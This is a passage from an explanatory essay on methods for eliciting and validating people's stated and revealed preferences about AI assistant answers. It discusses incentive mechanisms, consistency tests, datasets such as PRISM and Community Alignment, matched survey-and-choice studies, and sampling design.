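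An analyst can correct the result if the site logged the display order. Out of 1,000 votes, A came first in 800 and won 480 of them, and it came second in 200 and won 80. She divides each group of votes by the probability of its display order (0.8 or 0.2), so the 480 wins become 600 and the 80 become 400. A then has 1,000 wins out of a weighted total of 2,000, or 50%. But the 200 votes with A second now make up half of the total weight, so the site would need about 1,560 votes with this split to match the precision of 1,000 balanced votes. Weighting could not correct the result if the site had always shown A first.

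When Kirk and colleagues had a language model play the participants, it showed much stronger position biases than the people did, as GPT-5.4 had with the life stories.

### Making a choice count

Researchers can check a prediction against what happens and reward accuracy. Participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a person's behalf, and earned 10 cents whenever they came within 10% of its average choice. Researchers can't check a preference this way, so they carry out what people choose. Anyone who misreports a preference then risks getting something they like less. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if answering truthfully is in the person's interest.

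The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, first described in 1964, does this for prices. Suppose a week's subscription to an AI assistant is worth exactly $6 to someone. She writes down a bid, and a computer draws a price between $0 and $10, with every price equally likely. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the subscription at the drawn price. Otherwise she pays nothing and gets nothing.

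Her bid decides whether she buys, but not how much she pays, so she can't get a better price by bidding low. If she bids $4 and the computer draws $5, she misses the chance to pay $5 for something worth $6 to her. If she bids $8 and it draws $7, she has to pay $7 for it. Bidding $6 avoids both mistakes. She then buys 60% of the time at an average price of $3, so her average gain is 0.6 × (6 − 3) = $1.80. Bidding $4 gives 0.4 × (6 − 2) = $1.60, and bidding $8 gives 0.8 × (6 − 4) = $1.60.

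Bidding her true value is still her best choice, but a bid of $5.50 would lower her average gain by only about one cent, so she has very little reason to work out her value precisely. She also has to understand the mechanism, and people who are used to haggling may bid low out of habit.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), researchers gave participants a fixed sum, from which they bid for an AI tool using this method. Those who got the tool attempted a task that paid $0.50 for success. Someone who cared only about her average winnings would bid $0.25 if she thought she had a 50% chance of succeeding. A cautious person with the same confidence would bid less, and so would someone who disliked the work. The bid shows what the whole opportunity is worth to a participant, but not how much of that value comes from her opinion of the tool.

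The mechanism can also price things that nobody sells. In *Creative destruction* (2026), participants designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent. Other participants could pay up to $1.00 to play one of these games instead of a basic version, and the designer earned what the player was willing to pay. Before starting, designers also stated how much they would pay to do the design job rather than skip it, which measured how much they valued the work.

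Kirk and colleagues used the same bidding format for weekly subscriptions to their four models. People bid $0.43 more for the personally adapted version than for the ordinary model. But the bids were hypothetical, so the bidding rule couldn't reward people for bidding truthfully.

Researchers can also reverse the mechanism and ask for the lowest payment a person would accept to give something up. If a randomly drawn offer is at least that high, the person gives it up and receives the offered amount. *The economic effects of Facebook* (2020) reports a study with 1,769 participants in which researchers at a large US university asked this about giving up Facebook for a week.

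Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, gave each participant a single yes-or-no question instead. They recruited a representative sample of US Facebook users and offered each of them a payment of between $1 and $1,000 to give up Facebook for a month. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out the choice of one randomly chosen person in every 200. If that person had accepted the offer, the researchers checked that she had stayed off Facebook and paid her at the end of the month.

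The researchers offered many people different amounts to give up Facebook and estimated the price at which half would accept. This was $48.49 in 2016 (95% confidence interval about $32 to $72) and $37.76 in 2017 (about $27 to $52). The intervals overlap, so the researchers could not tell whether the value had fallen.

Researchers can afford to make large offers by carrying out only one choice in 200. Even if everyone offered $1,000 accepted, the average cost would be $5 per person. Participants still have a reason to answer truthfully, because an answer has consequences only if the researchers select it, and then they do exactly what it says. But a careless answer also costs participants less. Someone who would be happy to leave for $40 but thoughtlessly refuses $50 has a 1 in 200 chance of missing out on a $10 gain, an average loss of 5 cents.

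The answers were nevertheless consistent with how participants used social media. Participants who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there demanded more money, while those who also used Instagram or YouTube demanded less. Prices from the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism did not differ significantly from those in the yes-or-no experiment.

These prices depend on the exact choice the researchers offered. In a laboratory experiment with European students, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median price for a month without WhatsApp was €536, compared with €97 for Facebook and zero for Twitter. The median for Twitter may be zero only because most of the students didn't use it, in which case it doesn't show how much Twitter's users valued the service. The students who valued WhatsApp highly explained that they relied on it to coordinate with family, friends and colleagues.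 Each student was asked about giving up WhatsApp while everyone else stayed on it, so the price doesn't show what they would want if the whole group could move to another app together.

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this gap can be very large for free digital services, because people aren't used to paying for them. A project that prices one assistant by what people would pay for it and another by what they would accept to give it up will find a difference even if people like both equally.

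People can be asked to give up something other than money for what they choose. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants worked through ten tasks. In each of the first nine, they said which way they were leaning and then whether they wanted to talk to an AI chatbot about the task. Anyone who did would lose the chance to talk to the chatbot about the last task. The researchers carried out one of these decisions for a random 1% of participants. They couldn't attach this tradeoff to the tenth task because participants had no later conversation to give up.

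Incentives do not make up for a confusing question. A wording error in one of that study's tasks appears to have reversed people's answers, so those who valued something less gave higher figures. The researchers report that the error didn't affect their conclusions, but a real payment would have rewarded participants for answering the question they thought they were being asked. Asking a few dozen people in a pilot to explain in their own words what they think they are choosing can catch many such mistakes.

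### Choices that contradict each other

Before fitting a model, an analyst can test whether a person's choices are consistent. Suppose coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2 on Monday, and someone buys one coffee and two teas. On Tuesday coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1, and she buys two coffees and one tea. She spends $5 each day, but she could have bought the other day's drinks for $4 (2 × $1 + 1 × $2 on Monday, and 1 × $2 + 2 × $1 on Tuesday). Her Monday choice therefore suggests that she prefers Monday's drinks, while her Tuesday choice suggests that she prefers Tuesday's. These choices violate Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference.

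The economist Sydney Afriat devised an index of how serious such a contradiction is. The analyst shrinks all the person's budgets by the same proportion and checks whether she could still have afforded the other option with money left over. At 90% of her budget she would have had $4.50, more than the $4 price of the other drinks, so the contradiction remains. At 80% she would have had $4 and the other drinks would have used it all, so the contradiction disappears. The Afriat efficiency index is the largest proportion at which the choices no longer conflict, here 0.8. A consistent person scores 1. A score of 0.8 can be read to mean that she got no more out of her money than a consistent shopper could have got with 20% less.

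That reading depends on her tastes staying the same. Rothbard would say she may have changed her mind overnight, and the index can't rule this out. Perhaps she took the higher price as a sign of quality, or bought drinks for a colleague on one of the days.

A high consistency score can mean little if people had no chance to be inconsistent. If a shopper has $5 to spend on Monday and $50 on Tuesday, at the same prices, and spends all of it each day, her choices can't contradict each other, because she couldn't have afforded Tuesday's purchase on Monday. Researchers need prices and budgets that make inconsistency possible. They can then compare people's scores with those of a computer that picks at random.

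An analyst can check votes between AI answers for consistency, even without prices, by looking for cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or by showing the same pair twice. Kirk and colleagues asked people to both rate and rank the same four conversations, and the highest-rated conversation ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Much of the inconsistency in such data probably comes from options that people like about equally, so excluding everyone with a contradiction would remove many careful participants.

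### Preferences and errors

Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass every consistency test, whether or not she likes long answers. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that observing more of her behaviour can't show whether she does. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any set of actions and any reward function, some planner would produce those actions from that reward function.

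Three explanations fit the woman's record perfectly. She may like long answers and pick what she likes. She may like short answers and reliably pick the opposite of what she likes. Or she may not care about length and pick the longer answer anyway. Since all three predict the same choice in every case, no number of further choices would help an analyst decide between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Reversing both what the person wants and how she pursues it turns the first explanation into the second. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same, and the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first. The third is probably simpler than any realistic account of a human being, which would have to describe her biases. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, because they measure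 an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and that length depends on the programming language.

The woman's record contains no evidence against the explanation that she reliably picks what she dislikes. We reject that explanation because of what we know about people. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst has to make assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. They add that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, which suggests that we already share many of these assumptions.

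The logit model makes an assumption of this kind, since it treats mistakes as random and equally likely in either direction. That is reasonable for slips of attention but not for a mistake that many people keep making. If the woman picks long answers only because she wrongly assumes that more text means more care, the model will count her mistake as a preference for length, and an assistant trained on it will pad its answers.

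A researcher can test for this error by padding one answer with text that adds no information and telling a random subset of participants about the padding. If the informed participants stop picking the padded answer, the others were probably misjudging it. The test assumes that people choose more in line with their preferences when they know more about the options, which few people would dispute here but the experiment can't prove.

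### Options that differ too little

People's choices also reveal little when the options are nearly the same. Each extra hundred words added 0.3 to the value of an answer for the woman. If two answers differ by 10 words, the gap in value is 0.03 and she picks the longer one with probability 51%, which is hard to distinguish from indifference. If they differ by 300 words, the gap is 0.9 and the probability is 71%. In the logit model, the amount that one choice contributes to an estimate of her taste for length is proportional to

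(difference in length)² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the probability that she picks the longer answer. By this measure, one choice between answers that differ by 300 words is worth about 740 choices between answers that differ by 10. The gap can also be too large, because P × (1 − P) approaches zero when she is almost certain to pick the same option every time. And if the two answers are equally long, even an unlimited number of choices will reveal nothing about her taste for length.

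People's votes on a model's answers can't reveal moral or religious values that none of the answers reflect, which matters when collecting preferences from several countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, the votes can't show who wanted a religious one.

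Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposing values, one was balanced and one was the default answer from a Llama model. They focused their analysis on two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from tradition and religion to secular reasoning, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression.

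Most people's average choices were near the middle of both dimensions, but in every country a substantial number fell clearly towards each combination of values. When the researchers gave the prompts to 21 language models in English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, and their scores covered only 41% of the range of people's scores. Some of the spread among people is noise, though. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension was based on about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three purpose-written answers would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle, on a scale from 0 to 1.

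Developers usually generate the answers that people vote on by sampling a model several times independently. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four such answers included one with traditional values and 30% included one with survival values. They proposed negatively correlated sampling instead, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. They did this by asking a single model to write all four answers at once and represent diverse values, which raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

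They then used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and a default one from Llama. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers, which they can't do with ordinary live votes. The annotators also explained 44% of their choices. They came from a data-labelling platform and, unlike the 15,000 people in the survey, are not a representative sample, although 2,215 of them form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

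Zhang and colleagues tested whether more varied answers help a model learn. They used prompts from PRISM to train models to favour one value at a time. When fine-tuned on the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 different models, the models beat the untrained ones on that value only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. When fine-tuned on varied answers from a single model, they won about 70–90% of the time.

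GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, both picked the preferred answers in this experiment and judged the results. It agreed with human labels in 86% of test cases on the first dimension and 78% on the second. The experiment is good evidence that a model can't learn a preference when the answers barely differ on it, but it doesn't show that people would like the resulting assistants.

A model asked for variety may write a clumsy religious answer because it rarely produces one. People may then reject the answer for its style, and the analyst will underestimate how many wanted a religious answer. A request for diverse values also won't necessarily produce answers that differ in length, humour or willingness to disagree with the user, so a developer who wants to learn people's preferences about these traits has to vary them too.

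## Collecting statements and choices from the same people

Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 people and 70% say they want short answers, but in votes by 1,000 other people, the shorter answer wins only 45% of the time. People may say one thing and choose another, or the voters may like long answers more than the survey respondents do. She could rule out the second explanation by splitting one group at random, surveying half and collecting votes from the rest. But she would still have only averages, which don't show whether each person's votes match what that person says.

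To learn how many people choose what they say they want, the developer needs matched data, meaning statements and choices that she can link to the same person. Suppose 60% of a group say they want short answers and 60% mostly choose them. These may be the same people, or 40% of the group may ask for short answers and choose long ones while another 40% do the reverse, leaving only 20% who choose what they ask for. In general, if a share p of people say they want something and a share q choose it, the share whose choices contradict their statements can be anywhere from |p − q| to the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

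Linking a person's statements to her choices holds only the person constant. She may have answered a question about AI in general and then chosen between two answers about her taxes, or she may have changed her mind in between. Researchers have to address these differences when they design the study.

### PRISM

Several of the findings so far come from PRISM, the best-known matched dataset on AI answers. In November and December 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, as they report in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In the survey, participants wrote down how they wanted an AI to behave, then used sliders to rate the importance of several qualities, such as being factual or safe.

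Of these people, 1,396 went on to hold a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models that are now outdated. Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued with the model they had rated highest. After the conversation, they rated how well the answer they had liked best did on seven of the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality had mattered in their choice. The researchers therefore know, for example, how important each participant said factuality was in general, how factual they found the answer, and how much that mattered in their choice.

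Kirk and colleagues call the ratings people gave in conversation "contextual preferences". They avoid the term "revealed preferences" because economists attach assumptions to it that PRISM does not test.

The table compares people's survey answers with what they said about their choices, averaged over each person's conversations. The correlations come from Kirk and colleagues, and the means and standard deviations come from Chen and colleagues, who reanalysed the data.

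| Quality | Importance in the survey, 0–100 (mean) | Spread between people (standard deviation) | Correlation: importance in the survey and in choices | Correlation: performance and importance in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 80.5 | 25.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 22.2 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Reflecting my values | 54.2 | 26.3 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 16.2 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
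| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 14.3 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 19.8 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 16.2 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. That share is about 2% for factuality and only 9% even for safety. People who called factuality vital in the survey were barely more likely than others to say later that they had picked an answer for being factual. Survey ratings for factuality correlated slightly more strongly with how much people later said fluency had mattered (0.18) than with how much they said factuality had. These weak correlations may therefore come partly from a general tendency to set sliders high.

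Kirk and colleagues are cautious about why people's statements and choices differ. People may struggle to say what they want without a particular answer in front of them, or may say what they think the researchers hope to hear. Someone who cares about safety may find none of the four answers safe, or may never have raised a topic where safety was at issue. The task may also have led people to set their usual priorities aside, for example because provoking an outrageous model was fun.

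The sliders are another likely cause. Most people rated factuality close to the top, and ratings that barely vary can't do much to predict how people differ on anything else. The three qualities whose ratings varied most (values, safety and creativity) also have the three highest correlations. Requiring people to rank the qualities might have produced a closer match.

The much higher correlations in the last column are not a fair standard of comparison, because people rated an answer's performance and their reasons for choosing it in the same sitting and in nearly the same words. A participant who had just said that an answer was well written would find it natural to add that she chose it for that reason. Safety is the exception, at 0.40, because people often thought an answer was safe without giving this as a reason for picking it.

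The correlations compare what people said before the conversations with what they said afterwards, because a reason given for a choice is also a statement. They don't include the choices themselves, which is another problem with reading these figures as a gap between what people say and what they do.

Chen and colleagues compared the survey with the ratings, and the result depended on how they measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words as a stand-in for factual content. Across the seven qualities, people who gave a quality higher priority did not detectably reward its stand-in more in their ratings. The researchers then used other participants' opinions of the model that had written the answer. By this measure, people tended to reward what they had said they wanted. The link was small, at about one point on the 100-point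 rating scale in standardised terms, and it disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality.

A count of capitalised words is a poor measure of what people mean by "factual", and here it barely tracked how factual participants thought the answers were. A researcher with only that measure would have concluded that people don't know what they want. Other people's opinions are also an imperfect measure, because they average over many raters and cover only answers that somebody had already picked as best, which may account for some of their advantage over the count.

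A model trained on everyone's ratings put 65.8% of new pairs of answers in the right order. Chen and colleagues found no detectable improvement when they added the priorities each person had stated with the sliders. Adding people's written comments on earlier conversations, such as requests for shorter answers, raised that share by 0.13 percentage points.

### Instructions and choices about lotteries

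PRISM participants had little reason to think hard about the survey, because their answers had no consequences. The economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang gave people a reason in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the experiment in which people conveyed their preferences better by choosing than by writing. The September 2026 version reports on 267 American adults who each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a small certain payment or a chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote an instruction telling an AI how to choose between lotteries for them, while their earlier choices were still visible. Finally, they made choices from 13 new pairs.

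The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy her instruction, and had each predict her new choices. They paid each participant for one randomly chosen lottery, which could come from her own new choices or from a choice an AI had made for her, so a careless instruction could cost her money. They didn't tell participants that they would compare the new choices with the AI's predictions. A participant who knew might have chosen according to her instruction just to make the AI look good.

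| What the AI had to go on | Share of new choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

Without any information about a person, the AI predicted 65% of her answers correctly, because most people answer some lottery questions the same way. Giving it her instruction raised accuracy by six points, while giving it her choices raised accuracy by nine. The three-point difference is statistically clear but small, amounting to about two more correct predictions for every five people who each answer 13 questions.

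The AI did as well when it was given only two of a person's choices as it did with her instruction, as long as the questions were hard or designed to detect departures from standard theory. With two easy questions it reached only 68%, because nearly everyone answers them alike. This fits the earlier point about options that differ too little or too much. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so the AI got nothing from them that a conventional analysis would have missed.

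The instruction that Claude wrote is evidence that the problem was in the writing, because Claude had the same information as the participants and its text worked about as well as the choices themselves. People wrote about 240 characters on average, with words like "highest" and "chance". Claude wrote about 1,550 and referred to expected value far more often. But when the analysis was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model wrote instructions that predicted only 71% of choices, no better than the human ones. It reached 74% when the researchers gave it Claude's instructions.

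Written instructions predicted choices less accurately for people who departed from standard theory. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both chances by four gives a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. According to expected utility theory, she should still prefer the $30 option, but many people switch. Among participants without such inconsistencies, Ellis and Huang found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions from instructions and predictions from choices. Each additional inconsistency lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 points and from choices by 2.6. One possible reason is that someone who treats certainty as special has more to explain in writing, while her choices reveal that preference even if she cannot put it into words.

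Choices gave better predictions for 46% of people, instructions did for 28%, and 27% were tied. Chance could produce much the same split, so it doesn't establish that a quarter of people state their preferences better than their choices reveal them. The two sources gave different predictions on 25% of questions. Choices were three points more accurate overall, so they must have been right on about 14% of all questions where instructions were wrong, and wrong on about 11% where instructions were right. That means choices were right in 56% of conflicts. If that rate were the same for everyone and conflicts arose at random, then over 13 questions choices would predict better for about 47% of people, instructions would for 31%, and 22% would tie.

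The same reasoning applies to participants' decisions about whether the AI should act on their choices or their instruction. Where the two differed in accuracy, 56% of people picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. If much of the difference for any one person was luck, that person could not have foreseen it. Still, those who relied on their instruction expected it to do better than their choices, and on average it did worse.

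Ellis and Huang also gave AI models both sources at once. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. They link this difference to training, because Anthropic puts more emphasis on stated goals. Claude therefore relied more on the slightly less accurate source. That may still be appropriate for an assistant, because people who write instructions usually expect them to be followed. But if a developer gives a model someone's instructions and history without saying how to weigh them, the weighting will depend on which model the developer uses.

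These results come from one country and one kind of choice. Many of the new lotteries were also slight variations on the old ones, which made past choices better predictors because people tend to answer nearly identical questions the same way. Instructions may do better when the next decision is unlike any previous one. But participants wrote their instructions while looking at what they had just chosen, and someone filling in a settings page from memory would probably write worse ones.

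### The Global Preference Survey

Collecting both statements and choices from everyone is expensive. A cheaper approach is to collect both from a small group, find which questions predict their choices, and ask everyone else only those questions. The Global Preference Survey used this approach for six preferences: willingness to take risks, patience, trust, altruism, willingness to return favours, and willingness to punish unfairness.

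Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *The Preference Survey Module*, had 409 students in Bonn answer 199 survey questions and make choices for real money. To measure risk-taking, for example, they offered each student 21 choices between a safe payment and a lottery with a 50% chance of 1,000 points (€8). The safe payment rose from 0 to 1,000 points in steps of 50. A student who took the lottery over a safe 350 points but preferred a safe 400 valued the lottery at between 350 and 400 points. Since the lottery pays 500 points on average, she was somewhat averse to risk. The researchers ran a second version with slightly different amounts and averaged the results to reduce the effect of careless answers.

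For each preference they had about 30 candidate questions, and they chose the combination that best predicted the paid choices. With so many candidates, some will predict well in one sample by luck, so they also checked how well the questions predicted choices not used in the selection. For most preferences they ended up with two questions. One usually described the experiment and asked what the person would do in it, without any payment. The other asked for a general self-assessment, such as how willing the person was to take risks.

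Researchers then translated the questions, adjusted the sums of money to each country and tested the questions in a range of places. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, by Falk, Becker and colleagues, reports that the final questions went out with the 2012 Gallup World Poll and that the dataset covers 76 countries. The evidence that answers predicted choices came from students at one German university, and in most of the 76 countries nobody had checked whether they did.

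In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) repeated the Bonn study with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States, using the same experiments, to test how well its findings hold in other countries. Answers to many of the survey questions were also significantly related to paid choices there, but the strength of the relation varied and was sometimes slight. The relation was weaker for several preferences in Kenya, and for willingness to punish unfairness in most countries.

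In every country, people's answers to a hypothetical version of an experiment were the best predictor of what they did in the real one. If the researchers had selected their questions in another country, they would have picked the same hypothetical ones but often different self-assessments. Two earlier studies, of poor households in Kenya and students in Iran, had found that self-assessments predicted choices poorly, but each had only about 100 participants. With a much larger sample, Kosfeld and colleagues found that self-assessments predicted choices better than in those studies, but added little to the predictions from hypothetical answers.

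The validation carries over fairly well for hypothetical choices and less reliably for self-descriptions. Hypothetical choices have an advantage, however, because they are almost the same task as the real ones. A student who misreads the table of payments will probably misread it both times, so her two answers will agree for a reason unrelated to risk.

Kosfeld and colleagues also doubt that paid choices are always the right standard. In their statistical analysis, hypothetical and paid choices grouped together while self-assessments grouped separately, perhaps because they measure a different aspect of the same preference. Survey answers predicted differences between individuals, including whether they smoked or held financial investments, better than paid choices did. Paid choices were more closely related to differences between countries, such as levels of corruption, but there were so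 few countries that this could easily be chance. A person may be cautious with €8 in a laboratory but reckless on a motorbike, and her general description of herself may also reflect how she rides.

Anyone collecting preferences about AI answers should ask people which of two specific answers they would want, as well as how much they value brevity or accuracy. If the project covers several countries, a few hundred people in each should both answer the questions and make real choices. Otherwise a question that works in one country but not another will look like a difference in taste. Kosfeld and colleagues tested only students, so their evidence doesn't show whether the questions work for farmers or pensioners in the same countries.

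### Linking a survey to usage records

A company with its own product can match its users' statements with choices they made in everyday life. Anthropic (2026) launched the Economic Index Survey in April 2026. Each month, it interviews a new random group of Claude users about AI and their work. In a report that June, Anthropic linked the answers to records of how the same people had used Claude between mid-May and early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and classified them using automated methods designed to protect privacy. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people.

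Linking respondents' answers to their sessions corrects an error that either source alone would produce. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. An analyst who guessed people's jobs from their conversations would have missed most of the managers, who apparently use Claude for other things.

Anthropic also asked people what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Their estimates were systematically higher than Anthropic's measure of how much of each occupation's work people already do with Claude. This is only a loose comparison of words with behaviour, because Anthropic compared occupations and didn't match each person's answer to her own record. The two figures also measure different things, since a translator may know that an AI could do most of her work and prefer to do it herself. Anthropic adds that heavy users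 were more likely to be in the survey, and that not everybody does every task in an occupation.

Anthropic compared each person's expectations with their use of Claude. It counted a session as automated when someone handed Claude a task with little or no input of their own. People with a higher share of automated sessions thought AI could do more of their work and were more optimistic about their pay, job security and prospects of finding a new job. They may have learned from experience what AI can do, or they may have handed over more because they were already enthusiastic. The results held when Anthropic accounted for how long each person had used Claude, but that is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

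None of this shows whether people describe their own behaviour accurately. To find out, Anthropic would have to ask users how often they hand over whole tasks and compare each answer with the same person's sessions. It has the records to do so, but a small sample of sessions gives an imprecise estimate of any one person's behaviour. If someone hands over half of her tasks, the share in 20 randomly chosen sessions will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and in five sessions by about 22. This noise makes the relation between what people say and what they do look weaker than it is.

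All the respondents used Claude fairly often. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Random invitations don't correct this imbalance because they go only to people who already have an account. The records also don't include what people do with other assistants, so someone who writes code with Claude and asks another company's assistant about her health will seem to have no interest in medical advice.

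When Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back for PRISM-X, they asked how acceptable various sources of information were for personalising an AI. On average, participants gave methods that rely on people's own statements and ratings 74 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences without asking 53. Chat histories scored in between, since people found them useful but felt they had less control. A project that requires people to share their chat histories will probably lose some of those who care most about privacy, and its results will then leave out their preferences.

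### Stating first or choosing first

Collecting a statement and a choice from the same person creates a problem that separate samples don't have, because whichever comes first can influence the other. A woman who has just said that she wants short answers may pick the shorter one to be consistent, or because the question made her notice length. If she chooses first, she may describe a preference that fits her choice. In both cases her statements and choices will agree more than they would have otherwise, and the researcher will underestimate the gap between stated and revealed preferences.

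The studies above differ in how well they can detect this. All PRISM participants filled in the survey before their conversations, so the data can't show whether the survey changed their ratings. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order of the questions within the survey, and Chen and colleagues found no clear sign that the order mattered. Ellis and Huang's participants all made choices, wrote instructions and then chose again. Writing the instructions could have influenced the final choices, and there was no comparison group that skipped this step.

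Falk and colleagues took more care in Bonn. They held two sessions a week apart and never asked survey questions about a preference in the same session as the paid choices that measured it. In the first week, about half of the students made choices about risk and patience and answered questions about social preferences such as trust, while the rest did the reverse. The groups swapped in the second week. Kosfeld and colleagues kept this arrangement in all five countries.

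Randomising the order also lets a researcher measure its effect. Suppose 60% of those who choose first pick the short answer, compared with 70% of those who state their preference first. Stating a preference first has then raised the figure by 10 points. The researcher can still estimate the gap between statements and choices without this influence by comparing the statements of people who stated first with the choices of people who chose first, because neither group had done the other task yet. This comparison doesn't link each person's statement to their own choice, so she needs the matched data as well. She also needs large enough groups. With 200 people in each, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 10 points, and with 1,000 in each, about 4.

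With a week's gap, some people won't come back, and those who do may have changed their minds. The second risk seems small for general wishes about AI. When Kirk and colleagues showed the returning participants what they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people may be reluctant to disown their own words, so having them write a new statement before seeing the old one would be a stronger test.

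Another way to keep the first task from determining answers to the second is to use different items in each. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), researchers showed young adults a mock social media feed of eight posts and recorded which ones they engaged with. The participants then divided a budget of coins among eight other posts from the same categories to show what they wanted more of. Because the posts were new, participants couldn't simply repeat their earlier choices. But only the coins were limited, so someone could click on gossip and give it no coins without contradicting herself, since she might like it a little but like other things more. For a fair comparison, researchers should limit both clicks and coins, or neither.

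The timing and format of questions about reasons matter too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked participants to rate how much each feature of the options had influenced their decisions, then compared these ratings with a statistical model of each person's choices. People who had relied on very few features still tended to rate additional features as relevant. Rankings of the features fitted participants' choices more consistently than ratings did. Asking for reasons after every choice also risks drawing people's attention to features they would otherwise have ignored in the next choice.

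For a developer who wants to compare what people say about AI answers with what they choose, these considerations suggest the following order:

1. Ask for consent to link the person's answers and choices, and describe the topic in general terms. Don't mention that you are looking for contradictions.
2. Assign people at random to state first or choose first, and record which they did.
3. In the session for statements, ask what they want in their own words before showing any list, so that the list doesn't supply the answer. Then have them rank the qualities, and ask which of a few described answers they would prefer.
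4. Hold the session for choices about a week later, or earlier for the other half. Use prompts on similar topics with new answers, and don't remind people of what they said.
5. Ask for reasons only after the last choice.
6. At the very end, show people where their words and choices differ and ask how they would want an assistant to behave. Store the reply as a new statement with its own date, and keep the original answers unchanged.

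If people can come only once, the developer should still randomise the order and put an unrelated task in between. If the choices come from usage records, she should take them from before the invitation, so the survey can't have influenced them. Anthropic's survey began in April and its usage records start in mid-May, so some people had probably answered the questions before the sessions Anthropic studied.

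The last step would help with the woman who asks for short answers and picks long ones. She might say she hadn't noticed and would like the assistant to follow her instruction, or that she never meant "short" as a word limit.

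## Whom to sample and what to record with each answer

Matched data can show whether one person chooses what they say they want. To learn what a population wants, a researcher also has to know how the people in her data differ from the rest of that population. She has to record the circumstances of each answer when she collects it, because she can rarely reconstruct them later.

### Census-matched, quota and volunteer samples

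In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Most of the AI studies described so far instead recruited from online panels or a company's own users, so the researcher must decide what mix of people to recruit.

A census-matched sample has the same mix as the population on a few characteristics, usually age, gender and ethnicity, so it contains few members of small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a matched sample of 1,000 includes 50 of its members, and any percentage for that group has a margin of error of up to 14 points. In a quota sample, the researcher sets the number of people from each group in advance. She could recruit 500 members of the small group, which cuts the margin to about 4 points, and then give each of them less weight when estimating the whole population's opinion.

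A volunteer sample can be large and cheap, but volunteers for AI projects tend to be young men. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the PRISM paper, gives two examples. About 13,500 volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations, but only 270 answered a survey about themselves. Among those who had joined through the chat platform Discord, 89% were male and the median age was 26. Aya, a dataset in many languages, had about 3,000 contributors from 119 countries. Two-thirds were male, most were between 18 and 25, and a few people made most of the contributions.

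### People who do not use AI

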